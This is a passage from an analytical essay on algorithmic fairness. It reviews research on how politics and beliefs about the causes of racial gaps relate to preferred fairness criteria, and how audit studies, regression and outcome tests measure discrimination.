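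Some arguments on the other side also don't depend on a theory of causes. Watson-Daniels cites the philosopher Derrick Darby, who looks for objections to racial inequality that hold however one explains it. Someone who accepts such an objection could favour demographic parity while agreeing with Sowell about what caused the gap, and someone who believes in equal treatment could favour unawareness while agreeing with Kendi.

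## Whether politics and beliefs about causes predict the criterion people prefer

A person can blame social structures without wanting demographic parity, or blame individual conduct and still want parity. Lam's table may still describe public opinion well if few people hold these combinations of views. Researchers have decades of data on how Americans' politics relates to their explanations of inequality, but they know much less about how those explanations relate to the fairness criteria people prefer.

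### Partisan explanations since 1980

The US General Social Survey has asked since 1977 why Black Americans have worse jobs, income and housing than white Americans. Respondents agree or disagree with each of several explanations, including discrimination, a lack of educational opportunity, and a lack of motivation or will power. In 1977 Democrats and Republicans differed by less than ten percentage points on each of these. By 2020 they differed by nearly 60 points on discrimination, about 40 on education and over 25 on motivation.

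Democrats account for most of the change. The share of Democrats who blame discrimination rose from 45% in 2012 to 81% in 2020, while the share of Republicans who do has stayed between 20% and 25% since 2002. Members of both parties have become less likely to blame a lack of motivation. The parties therefore disagree much more about discrimination than about motivation, and many Republicans who reject discrimination as an explanation may not believe very firmly in the motivation explanation either.

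Democrats and Republicans also disagree more than they used to about inequality in general. In 1999, 73% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that most people can get ahead if they work hard. By 2019 the figures were 46% and 77%. The partisan gap also grew in the American National Election Study, from 23 points in 1984 to 35 in 2012, on whether the country's failure to give everyone an equal chance is a big problem.

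The pattern is less clear in the parties' platforms. Between 1980 and 2020, both parties blamed society and its institutions much more often than individuals or groups. Republicans blamed the government more than any other institution. From 1980 to 1996, over half of the explanations in their platforms referred to excessive government or badly designed policies. This is an external explanation, but someone who holds it is more likely to want fewer government programs than equal hiring rates.

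Some of the recent shifts were too large and too fast to come only from people changing parties. Many partisans probably adopted explanations from politicians they already supported. If voters take both their explanations and their policy preferences from their party, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

*Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them* (Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva, 2024) reports surveys of 11,403 Black and white adults in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and of 2,005 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2020. Respondents disagreed more about the causes of racial gaps than about their size. White Republicans tended to cite effort and individual decisions, while white Democrats and Black respondents tended to cite slavery, discrimination and racism. The teenagers were already divided in the same way, in line with their parents' party.

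About 75% of white Republicans also believed that an equally or less qualified Black person would get a job or college place ahead of a white person. So people on the right believe in discrimination too, but many of them think it is against white people. Lam's table includes this belief as the accusation of reverse discrimination that opponents make against affirmative action.

### From explanations to policies

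In the same survey, beliefs about causes predicted support for race-targeted policies better than party or the perceived size of the gaps did. Differences in beliefs and perceptions accounted for about 70% of the partisan gap in support. The 2018 General Social Survey shows a similar pattern among 967 respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for affirmative action at work was 0.25 higher among people who gave the external answer on discrimination, education and motivation than among people who gave it on none of the three, after adjusting for party, race, income and other characteristics. Support was 0.20 lower at the Republican end of the party scale than at the Democratic end.

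These correlations support Lam's argument, but "race-targeted policies" include fair housing laws, job training and reparations as well as preferential hiring. Alesina and colleagues found that only about a quarter of white respondents, whatever their party, supported preferential hiring or college admissions, compared with about half of Black respondents. Preferential hiring is the closest of these policies to Lam's affirmative action, so many white Democrats who blame discrimination evidently do not want the policy that Lam assigns to the left. They were much more willing to support policies that give Black children better opportunities, which do not change the hiring rule.

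Support also depends on how the question is worded. In a Gallup poll, 73% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supported "affirmative action programs" for racial minorities. The poll covered Democrats of all races, which explains part of the difference from the figure for preferential hiring. But people may picture outreach or training when they hear "affirmative action", so a survey that uses only that term cannot show whether they want equal selection rates.

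Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Beliefs About Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their related policy views. In 2017 they described Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment to 1,382 people from a panel representative of the US population. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send ten résumés on average to get one callback. Participants guessed how many applicants with Black-sounding names had to send, and earned $2 for the right answer, which was 15. About 35% guessed too low, 10% guessed correctly and 55% guessed too high. Democrats guessed about seven résumés more than Republicans.

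Haaland and Roth then gave the correct answer to a randomly chosen half of the participants. To check whether it had changed their beliefs, they asked everyone about a similar experiment on the rental site Airbnb, where hosts had rejected 51% of requests from people with white-sounding names. Participants guessed the rejection rate for Black-sounding names; the actual rate was 59%. Those who had received the information applied it to this different market. It raised the average guess by 4.2 percentage points among participants who had not overestimated discrimination in hiring, and lowered it by 5.8 points among those who had.

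The information changed participants' beliefs about discrimination but had no significant effect on their support for any of three policies: preferring a qualified Black candidate over an equally qualified white one, helping qualified Black candidates to get a job, and hiding applicants' names from employers. It did raise donations to a civil rights organization by 0.16 of a standard deviation among people who had not overestimated discrimination. Yet among participants who did not receive the information, those who saw more discrimination were also more likely to support hiring preferences, which is the correlation that Lam's argument requires.

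Two of these policies resemble Lam's central positions. Hiding names is a form of unawareness for human recruiters, and preferring the Black candidate is a mild form of affirmative action. But learning that employers discriminate gives people a reason to support either policy. When the external cause is present discrimination by the decision-maker, unawareness, which Lam places on the right, is one of the obvious remedies, because an employer who cannot see names cannot easily use them to discriminate.

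In a follow-up experiment, 1,720 people answered the policy questions about a week after the first survey, in a second survey that appeared unrelated. The information again brought their beliefs closer together but not their policy views. Support for the policies fell among Republicans who had underestimated discrimination. Haaland and Roth advise caution about this apparent backlash, because the group was small and there was no backlash in the main experiment.

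Alesina and colleagues also ran an experiment with three videos. One showed the income gap between Black and white Americans over 50 years, and another showed the gap in their children's chances of moving up. These two videos changed people's estimates of the gaps but not their policy views. The third, a three-minute animation about the causes and consequences of systemic racism, raised support for both race-targeted policies and redistribution.

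These results are not enough to show that explanations change minds and statistics don't, because the videos differed in more than their content. The animation, which a media company produced, tells a story about children, so sympathy may have contributed to its effect. Haaland and Roth also told people about a cause, with little effect on their policy views. One possible reason for the small effect is that a callback rate is a narrow fact. Someone can accept that white applicants get 50% more callbacks and still think that schools or families account for most of the income gap. Haaland and Roth suggest another reason, that people who had overestimated discrimination still found the true figure high enough to justify the policies they favoured.

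Other evidence suggests that beliefs about causes affect how people judge inequality. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* cites experiments by Cappelen and colleagues in which people accepted inequality more readily when they attributed it to effort than to luck. This link is the core of Lam's psychological argument, but someone can consider a gap unfair without believing that hiring should be used to close it.

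### Which inequalities people notice

Researchers gave people the evidence in these experiments, but outside the laboratory people have to notice it themselves, and their ideology affects what they notice. Hannah Waldfogel and colleagues report five studies with 8,779 participants in *Ideology selectively shapes attention to inequality* (2021). They compared social egalitarians, who object to some groups ranking above others, with anti-egalitarians. In one study, participants judged how speaking time was divided in a panel discussion and were paid more for accurate answers. Egalitarians were more accurate than anti-egalitarians when women had less time, but not when men did.

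LSE's *Political beliefs shape whether we notice social inequality* describes another of the studies, in which participants looked through applicants' CVs and learned whom an organization had hired. Egalitarians were more likely than anti-egalitarians to notice when the organization was biased against ethnic minorities, but the two groups were about equally likely to notice bias against white applicants.

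So two people who look at the same hiring record may notice different evidence about what caused the gap. Their ideology then helps produce their explanation, which in turn seems to confirm their ideology. Egalitarianism is not the same as voting Democratic, and these studies measured attention, not choice of policy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that people first work out what caused a gap and then base their politics or fairness criterion on that explanation.

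### Judging inputs, policies and accuracy

Three studies come closer to fairness criteria. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked which facts about a defendant a bail program may use. Lima and colleagues asked about programs that favour one group or neither. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked about programs that are more accurate for one group than for another.

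| Study | Participants | What they judged | Political views | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | 329 US residents | Inputs | Measured | Not stated |
| Lima and colleagues | 1,193 US residents | Policies | Measured | Some participants read about past discrimination |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 people, mostly with technical knowledge | Gaps in accuracy | Not reported | Amount of training data as a hint |

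Grgić-Hlača and colleagues described a program like COMPAS and asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of eight facts: the number of prior offences, the description and the severity of the current charge, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race. The average rating rose by 0.236 points with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, so the two extremes differed by about one point. The difference was largest for juvenile offences, and gender was the only fact for which it was not significant.

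Grgić-Hlača and colleagues relate this pattern to research in which conservatives explained poverty and crime by individual responsibility more often than liberals did. On this interpretation, conservatives see a juvenile record as something the defendant did, while liberals see it partly as a product of where the defendant grew up. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask participants what they thought causes crime. The pattern could also arise because liberals dislike bail algorithms and so rate every input lower. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offences 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did, about the same difference as two steps on the political scale.

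The ratings for race do not fit Lam's table. The rating rose by 0.192 points with each step to the right, but if unawareness is the right's criterion, conservatives should object to the use of race more than liberals do. All the political groups ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and adult record near the top and race near the bottom. Participants may have imagined a program that counts race against Black defendants, not one that uses race to correct for biased policing. If so, liberals could object to this use of race and still favour affirmative action. The question does not distinguish people who want programs to ignore race on principle from people who fear one particular use of it.

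About half the participants were liberal, a quarter were conservative, and very few were very conservative, which limits what the survey can show about the political right. Researchers also cannot assign people's politics at random, so the survey can establish only a correlation between politics and the criterion people prefer.

Lima and colleagues varied the policy itself in experiments on hiring (598 participants) and bail (595). They compared affirmative algorithms with ones that favour privileged groups or treat similar people alike. A control group in each experiment learned nothing about how the algorithm treated groups, and the descriptions did not name any group.

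On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the hiring experiment rated the equal-treatment algorithm 1.2 points fairer than the affirmative one and 2.1 points fairer than the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment the gaps were 2.0 and 2.2 points, so participants there disliked both kinds of favouritism about equally. The type of algorithm accounted for 14% to 19% of the variation in the hiring ratings that other measured factors left unexplained, while its interaction with politics accounted for only 2% to 3%. In the bail experiment this interaction was not significant, although the trend was similar.

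In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, while politics made no significant difference to views of the equal-treatment one. But when Lima and colleagues compared these two trends directly, they did not differ significantly on any measure. The trends in support differed by 0.14 points per political step, on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of the same size. The difference was clearer between the affirmative algorithm and the one that favoured the privileged, at 0.55 points per step. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that liberals and conservatives differ in how they compare the two kinds of favouritism, but weaker evidence that politics matters more for affirmative algorithms than for equal treatment.

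Lima and colleagues also tested something close to changing the stated cause. Some participants first read two paragraphs about how companies, or courts in the bail experiment, had long discriminated against marginalized groups and still did to some extent. Others only rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are in their country, and the rest did neither. Neither the paragraphs nor the rating task significantly affected how people rated any of the algorithms. In the hiring experiment, the group that read the paragraphs was recruited a week after the others, which weakens that comparison. In the bail experiment, the researchers recruited everyone at the same time and also found no significant effect.

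This null result is some evidence against the view that explanations determine preferences, but it does not refute it. Reading two paragraphs may not be enough to change people's beliefs about American history. The text also described discrimination in general and did not link it to a gap in these particular applicants' qualifications. When Lima and colleagues asked which groups are historically marginalized, liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and several other groups. They suggest that this difference explains the disagreement about affirmative algorithms. However, the same pattern would appear if party loyalty separately produced people's views about who is marginalized and their views about affirmative algorithms.

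These policies also do not correspond exactly to fairness criteria. Favouring marginalized applicants equalizes selection rates only if the preference exactly offsets the gap between groups, so supporting this policy is not the same as supporting demographic parity.

### When people accept a gap

Tong and colleagues asked people about results instead of policies, having them imagine a hospital that uses a program to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. In one scenario, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three joint models on a seven-point scale. One was right 88% of the time for both races, another was right 83% of the time for both, and the third stayed at 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

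The study asked 28 questions, combining seven versions of the accuracy figures with four versions of the amount of training data. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the joint models that treated the races alike. Without any information about the separate models, they rated equal accuracy at the higher level as the fairest. When the separate models differed by ten points, the joint model that kept the difference received the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker, reaching only p < 0.1 in three of the four comparisons.

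That last comparison is odd, because raising Race B's accuracy from 78% to 88% would help patients of Race B without harming patients of Race A. Tong and colleagues propose that people who consider the unequal model at least as fair may regard the gap as legitimate. Tong and colleagues also mention anchoring, the tendency to judge a result against the first figure one saw. Another possibility is that these people doubt a model could do better for Race B than one trained on Race B alone.

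The amount of data on each race is a clue to the cause of the gap. If there is more data on Race A and its results are better, the gap may come from neglecting Race B in data collection. If there is more data on Race A but its results are worse, cancer may be harder to detect in Race A. In the first case, participants did not significantly prefer any of the models. In the second, they gave significantly higher ratings to the model that kept the gap in three of four comparisons. This fits the idea that people tolerate gaps less when they suspect a flaw in the data. But the model that kept the gap had the highest average rating in both cases, and a significant result in only one case does not prove that the two differ.

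Tong and colleagues kept 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. Of the others, 186 did not finish, and the rest failed checks for speed, consistency or variety in their answers. Participants came mainly from university mailing lists and data science groups, and the survey did not ask what they thought had caused the gaps. The survey also tested equal accuracy, which differs from demographic parity. The imperfect predictor in the hiring example satisfies equal accuracy but not demographic parity.

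### Conflicting results on preferred metrics

Other researchers have asked about metrics more directly and reached different answers. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity came closest to people's judgements, both for predicting crime and for detecting skin cancer. According to Lima and colleagues, Harrison and colleagues found a preference for equal false positive rates in bail decisions, and Cheng and colleagues found a preference for equalized odds in predicting child maltreatment.

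Saxena and colleagues, in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), asked people how to divide loan money between two candidates with different repayment rates. Whatever the candidates' race, people preferred dividing the money in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the candidate with the higher rate. But they were more willing to give it all to that candidate when he or she belonged to a historically disadvantaged group. Demographic parity and equalized odds cannot express this attitude because their formulas treat the groups interchangeably.

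These studies differ in the decision participants considered and the criteria they could choose from. People who can choose only between equal accuracy and equal false positive rates cannot express a preference for equal selection rates. The stakes probably matter too. A false positive in a bail decision keeps someone in jail who would not have reoffended, so it is natural to care most about that error. If someone would choose different criteria for bail and for loans, their politics alone cannot predict the choice.

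Self-interest may also compete with politics and beliefs in shaping people's judgments of fairness. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu showed crowdsourcing workers the error rates of an algorithm that awarded a qualification to such workers. The error rates were either similar or unequal across demographic groups. According to a summary by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people considered the algorithm less fair when it decided against them.

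### A direct test

No participants in these experiments were told why one group had done worse and then asked which criterion the program should meet. Researchers could test this with the hiring example by telling all participants about the 60/40 gap in the records and randomly varying the reason given for it. The reason could be that members of Group A had studied harder, that the test was flawed, that discrimination had left Group B with worse schools, or that parents in Group A had read to their children more. A control group would get no reason.

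Since few people are familiar with the formulas, the researchers could present the criteria as results. Each of the following rules hires 100 people:

| Criterion | Hired from A | Of these, recorded as qualified | Hired from B | Of these, recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Equalized odds | 56 | 48 | 44 | 32 |
| Demographic parity, with random swaps | 50 | 43 | 50 | 33 |

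A separate question would ask whether the employer may use group membership to reach the chosen result. Otherwise the researchers could not distinguish people who want unawareness from people who want a particular ratio. Participants should also be able to choose training or wider recruitment instead, because many white Democrats in Alesina and colleagues' survey supported such measures but not preferential hiring.

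If Lam is right, people who read that the gap comes from hard work should mostly avoid demographic parity, while those who read that it comes from a flawed test or bad schools should mostly choose it. Politics should make little difference among people who accept the same explanation. If liberals and conservatives still choose differently after accepting that bad schools caused the gap, they probably disagree about what the employer owes the applicants. If demographic parity gains support only among people who read about a flawed test, "external explanation" is too broad a category to predict which criterion people prefer.

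The researchers would have to check that participants believed the reason they read, as Haaland and Roth did with their question about Airbnb. Invented groups would make the reason easier to accept but might remove the political feelings the researchers want to study. With real groups, many participants would probably reject any reason that contradicts what they already think, so a sensible design would include both kinds of groups.

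Such an experiment would also need many participants. Suppose 40% of people choose demographic parity after reading one reason and 50% after reading another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 people for each reason, or 780 in total. They would need roughly four times as many to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between liberals and conservatives in the effect of the reason. Each of Lima and colleagues' experiments had about 600 participants, too few even to compare two reasons.

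## What evidence can show about the causes of a gap

In the experiment just described, the researchers would tell participants why Group B had done worse, but a real employer has to find out. To investigate such gaps, researchers mostly send out matched applications, compare similar people statistically, look at how decisions turned out, or test the measures used to make the decisions. Each method can detect some causes of a gap but not others.

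### Matched applications

In an audit study, researchers randomly assign names that suggest a race or sex to fictitious job applications, send them to employers, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a systematic difference in replies can only come from how employers react to the names.

The résumé experiment that Haaland and Roth described to their participants was *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, an audit study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent 4,870 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The callback rate was 9.65% for white-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. Better résumés raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white-sounding names but by only 0.5 points for Black-sounding names, which was not statistically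 significant.

Later audits are large enough to show where discrimination is concentrated. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 applications to 108 companies, which replied to 24% of them. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so on average men and women received replies equally often. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of the employers by name.

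Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, report on 36,880 applications they sent in 2016 and 2017 for fictitious new graduates. The gap between white and Black men was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. The researchers also randomly gave some applicants a sales internship or programming and data skills. Each credential narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by about four points in jobs where employers can rely on tests, certificates and other checkable criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs where hiring depends more on the recruiter's judgement. Braun and colleagues conclude that subjective judgement allows more discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody can randomly assign the type of job, so another difference between the jobs could be responsible.

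An audit compares applicants whose records are equal, so it can't detect what made real applicants' records unequal. An employer who hires exactly the 60 and 40 people recorded as qualified would pass, whether the record reflects hard work, bad schools or a flawed test. Audits also leave out jobs that people find through friends, and most stop at the callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not convert their result into a gap in hiring or pay, so it does not show how much of the racial employment gap comes from discrimination by recruiters. It also does not show the motives of the recruiters, who may dislike a group or may treat a name as a clue to productivity.

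### Controlling for schooling

Real applicants differ in many ways at once. Researchers usually deal with this by using regression, which compares people who are alike on the measured characteristics.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a degree | 800 | 500 |
| Hired from among them | 560 (70%) | 325 (65%) |
| Applicants without a degree | 200 | 500 |
| Hired from among them | 40 (20%) | 75 (15%) |
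| All hired | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |

The overall gap is 20 points, but among people with the same schooling it is 5. The other 15 points arise because degrees are 30 points more common in Group A and a degree raises an applicant's chances by 50 points (0.3 × 50 = 15).

One reader of this table says the bias is 5 points, because she thinks people in Group A studied harder and an employer may prefer graduates. Another says it is 20 points, because he thinks discrimination in schools produced the difference in degrees and the employer is passing it on. They agree on every number but disagree about whether the schooling gap is itself an injustice, and no further analysis of these 2,000 applications will settle that.

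Even the remaining 5 points may not be bias. They could reflect something the employer knew about the applicants that is missing from the researcher's data, such as experience. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding more controls can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, or denying loans to people in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, although lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

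The choice of controls matters in real data too. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers earn $2,230 less a year when background characteristics are held constant. The gap is $3,740 when it includes the part that runs through those characteristics. The two readers of the hiring table would disagree in the same way about the $1,510 difference between these estimates.

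### Success rates and the problem of infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which does not require researchers to know everything the decision-maker knew. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has apparently demanded more of Black applicants. If police searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

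The outcome test can go wrong because it compares averages, whereas a double standard affects borderline cases. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine that some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Suppose police stop 100 drivers from each group, including 20 of these high-risk drivers, and search anyone whose risk is at least 10%. Of the 20 drivers searched in each group, about 15 white drivers and 10 Black drivers have contraband. The test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, even though officers applied the same standard to everybody. This error, known as the problem of infra-marginality, arises because drivers far above the 10% line affect the averages but provide no information about where the line is.

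*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) reduces the problem by also comparing how often officers search each group. In the example, officers search both groups equally often, so the combined test finds no discrimination. Gaebler and Goel prove that if officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, the officers are holding that group to a lower standard of suspicion. The proof assumes that as risk rises, the share of drivers who belong to that group only rises or only falls. Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

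Without this condition, search rates and success rates can together point to the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which police search "blue" drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is at least 25%, but "red" drivers only if their risk is at least 30%. This standard is harsher on blue drivers, yet police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both comparisons wrongly suggest discrimination against red drivers, because guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Gaebler and Goel found that their condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing, though they had to estimate people's risk from incomplete records.

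Even a correct outcome test detects only a double standard. An officer who treats a driver's race as evidence of guilt but searches everyone above the same estimated risk would pass. The test also depends on a reliable record of success. A search for contraband gives a clear result, but if an employer measures success by supervisors' ratings, any bias in those ratings would also bias the test.

### Testing the record

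Exam designers look for biased questions by comparing how members of different groups with the same total score answered each question. Suppose 80% of Group A members who scored 30 out of 40 answered a question correctly, but only 60% of Group B members with that score did. That question may depend on something other than ability, such as a word that is more familiar in one community. Friedler and colleagues cite doubts of this kind about SAT verbal questions. But the method uses the total score as its standard of ability, so if every question is equally unfair to Group B, no single question will stand out.

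Arrest records are harder to check. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. The COMPAS data can't show how much this contributes to the gap in recorded reoffending. If 65% of each group reoffended, and police caught 78% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones, the records would show the rates that Chouldechova found, 51% and 39%. They would show the same rates if police caught every reoffender and 51% of the Black group and 39% of the white group reoffended.

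Northpointe's defence of COMPAS has the same weakness. Suppose police rearrest 54% of defendants labelled high-risk in each group, so the label satisfies predictive parity. If police catch 78% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white ones, then 69% of the Black defendants with that label reoffended, compared with 90% of the white ones. The label would be much less accurate for Black defendants, and comparing it with arrests would not reveal this.

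Researchers can learn more from a second record that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey of crime victims, although victims can't always identify the offender. For bail, Yeom and Tschantz mention failures to appear in court, which the court observes directly. Such evidence would rarely give an exact rate of undetected crime, but it could narrow the plausible values of α, the fraction of a recorded gap that is real under their hybrid assumption.

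### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose definitions that cover both readings of the hiring table. *Direct discrimination* is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people from different groups who have the same record. *Systemic discrimination* is a difference that arises because direct discrimination elsewhere, for instance in schools, has already affected their records. *Total discrimination* is the whole difference in treatment between people who were equally qualified at some starting point:

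total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The researcher chooses the starting point, because the formula does not specify one. If it is the job application, the total in the hiring table is 5 points, all direct. If it is the first day of school, and the researcher assumes that the groups were equal then and that the schools discriminated, the total is 20 points, 5 direct and 15 systemic. Each reader's figure is therefore correct for one of these starting points.

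The characteristic held equal in a comparison can determine which group appears to be worse off. In a hypothetical example from Bohren and colleagues, a nurse takes down patients' medical histories and a doctor decides whom to screen for cancer. Among patients with identical notes, the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients. Among patients who gave the nurse identical answers, the doctor recommends it slightly more often for white patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. Among patients with the same actual cancer status, the doctor recommends it much more often for white patients, because Black patients are less likely to know their family history.

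Bohren and colleagues also measured systemic discrimination in two experiments. For one of them, they sent fictitious résumés to car-industry employers:

| Applicants | White names called back | Black names called back |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

An audit of experienced applicants alone would have found a gap of four points but missed that Black applicants have more trouble getting experience in the first place. Bohren and colleagues combined the callback rates with counts of local vacancies and a survey of 107 hiring managers about how often callbacks lead to offers. They estimate that systemic discrimination makes up about half of total discrimination when people apply for a second job in places with a typical number of vacancies. It matters less where jobs are very scarce or very plentiful, because the callback gap has less effect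 on who gains experience. They had to calculate this estimate because the applicants were fictitious and had no careers to follow.

In the other experiment, Bohren and colleagues had a language model write recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names, and asked 296 hiring managers how likely they were to recommend the applicants. Women with letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than men with letters written for men. When women had the men's letters, with only the name and pronouns changed, the gap was small and not statistically significant. An ordinary audit would give men and women the same letter, so it would find almost no discrimination. Letters by human referees might have a different effect, although earlier research found similar differences in wording in real letters.

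### Causes that reinforce each other

The formula gives a clear answer for the hiring table because the employer's bias is 5 points at both levels of schooling. If the employer instead hired 60% of Group B's graduates and 20% of its non-graduates, Group B would still get 400 jobs and the overall gap would still be 20 points, but the employer would be discriminating only against graduates.

If Group B had the same schooling as Group A, the gap would fall by 12 points, to 8. If the employer treated Group B the way it treats Group A, the gap would fall by 5 points, to 15. These reductions add up to 17 points, and the other three exist because Group B has fewer degrees and also benefits less from them. Bohren and colleagues' formula counts these three points as direct discrimination if the researcher averages over Group A's records (8 direct + 12 systemic), and as systemic if the researcher averages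 over Group B's (5 direct + 15 systemic). They suggest taking the mean of the two results, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show which category the three points belong in.

Studies have found such interactions in both directions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, a better résumé helped white applicants more than Black applicants, while in the car-industry experiment, experience helped Black applicants more.

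Dividing a gap between causes is even harder when one cause produces another. In an earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) randomly divided participants into two groups and let them choose how much effort to put into a task. Two companies paid them according to an imprecise measure of effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort, and participants who expected this made less effort, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated everyone alike.

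The groups were random, so they had no prior difference in diligence, and the unfair company's pay rule caused the gap in effort. A researcher who studied only the fair company would still find that differences in effort fully explained the gap in pay there, which sounds like an internal explanation. That gap would have disappeared if the unfair company had paid fairly, or if the underpaid participants had worked just as hard anyway. Each cause therefore accounts for the entire gap, and the internal and external shares add up to 200%. Loury's account of employers who expect little of Black workers has the same structure.

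The split may also depend on how researchers classify people's preferences. Bohren and colleagues describe an open debate about workers whose upbringing leads them to choose flexible hours or to avoid asking for a raise. The effects of these choices count as systemic discrimination only if the researcher includes the choices in the system under study.

A more useful question is often how much a particular change would shrink a gap. This question has an answer even when causes reinforce each other, and researchers can sometimes find it by experiment. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) points out that a mechanism that amplifies an inequity can also amplify a remedy. In the effort experiment, fair pay at one company would have closed the gap at both.

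### Which disagreements evidence can narrow

The employer with the 60/40 record could check whether its test missed qualified people by hiring some rejected applicants at random. Hiring 30 of Group B's 60 rejected applicants should produce about ten successes if the test missed 20 qualified people, and hardly any if the record is accurate. The trial would be expensive, and supervisors would have to judge the new workers fairly. But someone who trusted the test and someone who distrusted it could agree beforehand on which result would change their minds. People who disagree about whether the employer's recruiters discriminate now could do the same with an audit.

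Disputes about earlier causes are harder to resolve, partly because, as Traag and Waltman note, several causal graphs usually fit the same data. Historical records might show that Group B's schools had less money, but how much this affects today's applicants would be much less certain. These are still factual questions, and good evidence could reduce the disagreement between the two readers of the hiring table.

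Suppose readers came to agree that most of the schooling gap arose because parents in Group A read to their children more. Traag and Waltman would call the 15 points of the gap that arise through schooling a disparity only if some step in that causal path was unjustified. To decide that, readers would need a theory of which causes are unjust. A luck egalitarian and someone who shares Mason's view of bedtime stories would still disagree about whether those 15 points are unfair.

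## What each criterion does to the gap over time

Most people on both sides would like the gap to shrink, whether or not those 15 points are unfair, but they disagree about which rule would shrink it.

### Lam's feedback loops

Lam represents this disagreement with causal loop diagrams, in which arrows can form loops. A loop is reinforcing if a change leads to more change in the same direction, and balancing if the change leads to effects that counteract it. Lam combines three such patterns.

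In "success to the successful", two equally capable groups compete for the same resources. Group A starts with more by chance, so it succeeds more, and its record is then used to justify giving it more. Lam equates this pattern with unawareness, because decisions follow past data. In "limits to success", a constraint slows Group A, and Group B gets a chance to catch up. In "shifting the burden", Group B resents its smaller share and demands that decisions take group membership into account. This helps immediately, but Lam thinks it may create dependence. Borrowers who get loans they can't repay will default, which worsens their group's record. The group then demands more help, while nobody works on improving its qualifications.

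Lam's short-term analysis includes only the first pattern. In that analysis, unawareness harms the disadvantaged group, while affirmative action equalizes decisions. The long-term analysis adds the other two patterns, and the effect of unawareness rises to zero while the effect of affirmative action becomes negative.

Lam assumes the direction of all these effects but doesn't estimate their sizes, and direction alone can't determine which loop is stronger. Suppose the gap starts at 20 points and each round of decisions multiplies it by k. After ten rounds, the gap exceeds 50 points if k is 1.1 and shrinks to about 7 if k is 0.9. Lam's long-term result for unawareness requires the limits on Group A to be strong enough to bring k below 1. Those limits would presumably slow Group A under affirmative action too, and Lam doesn't explain why dependence should outweigh them.

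### A stereotype that makes itself true

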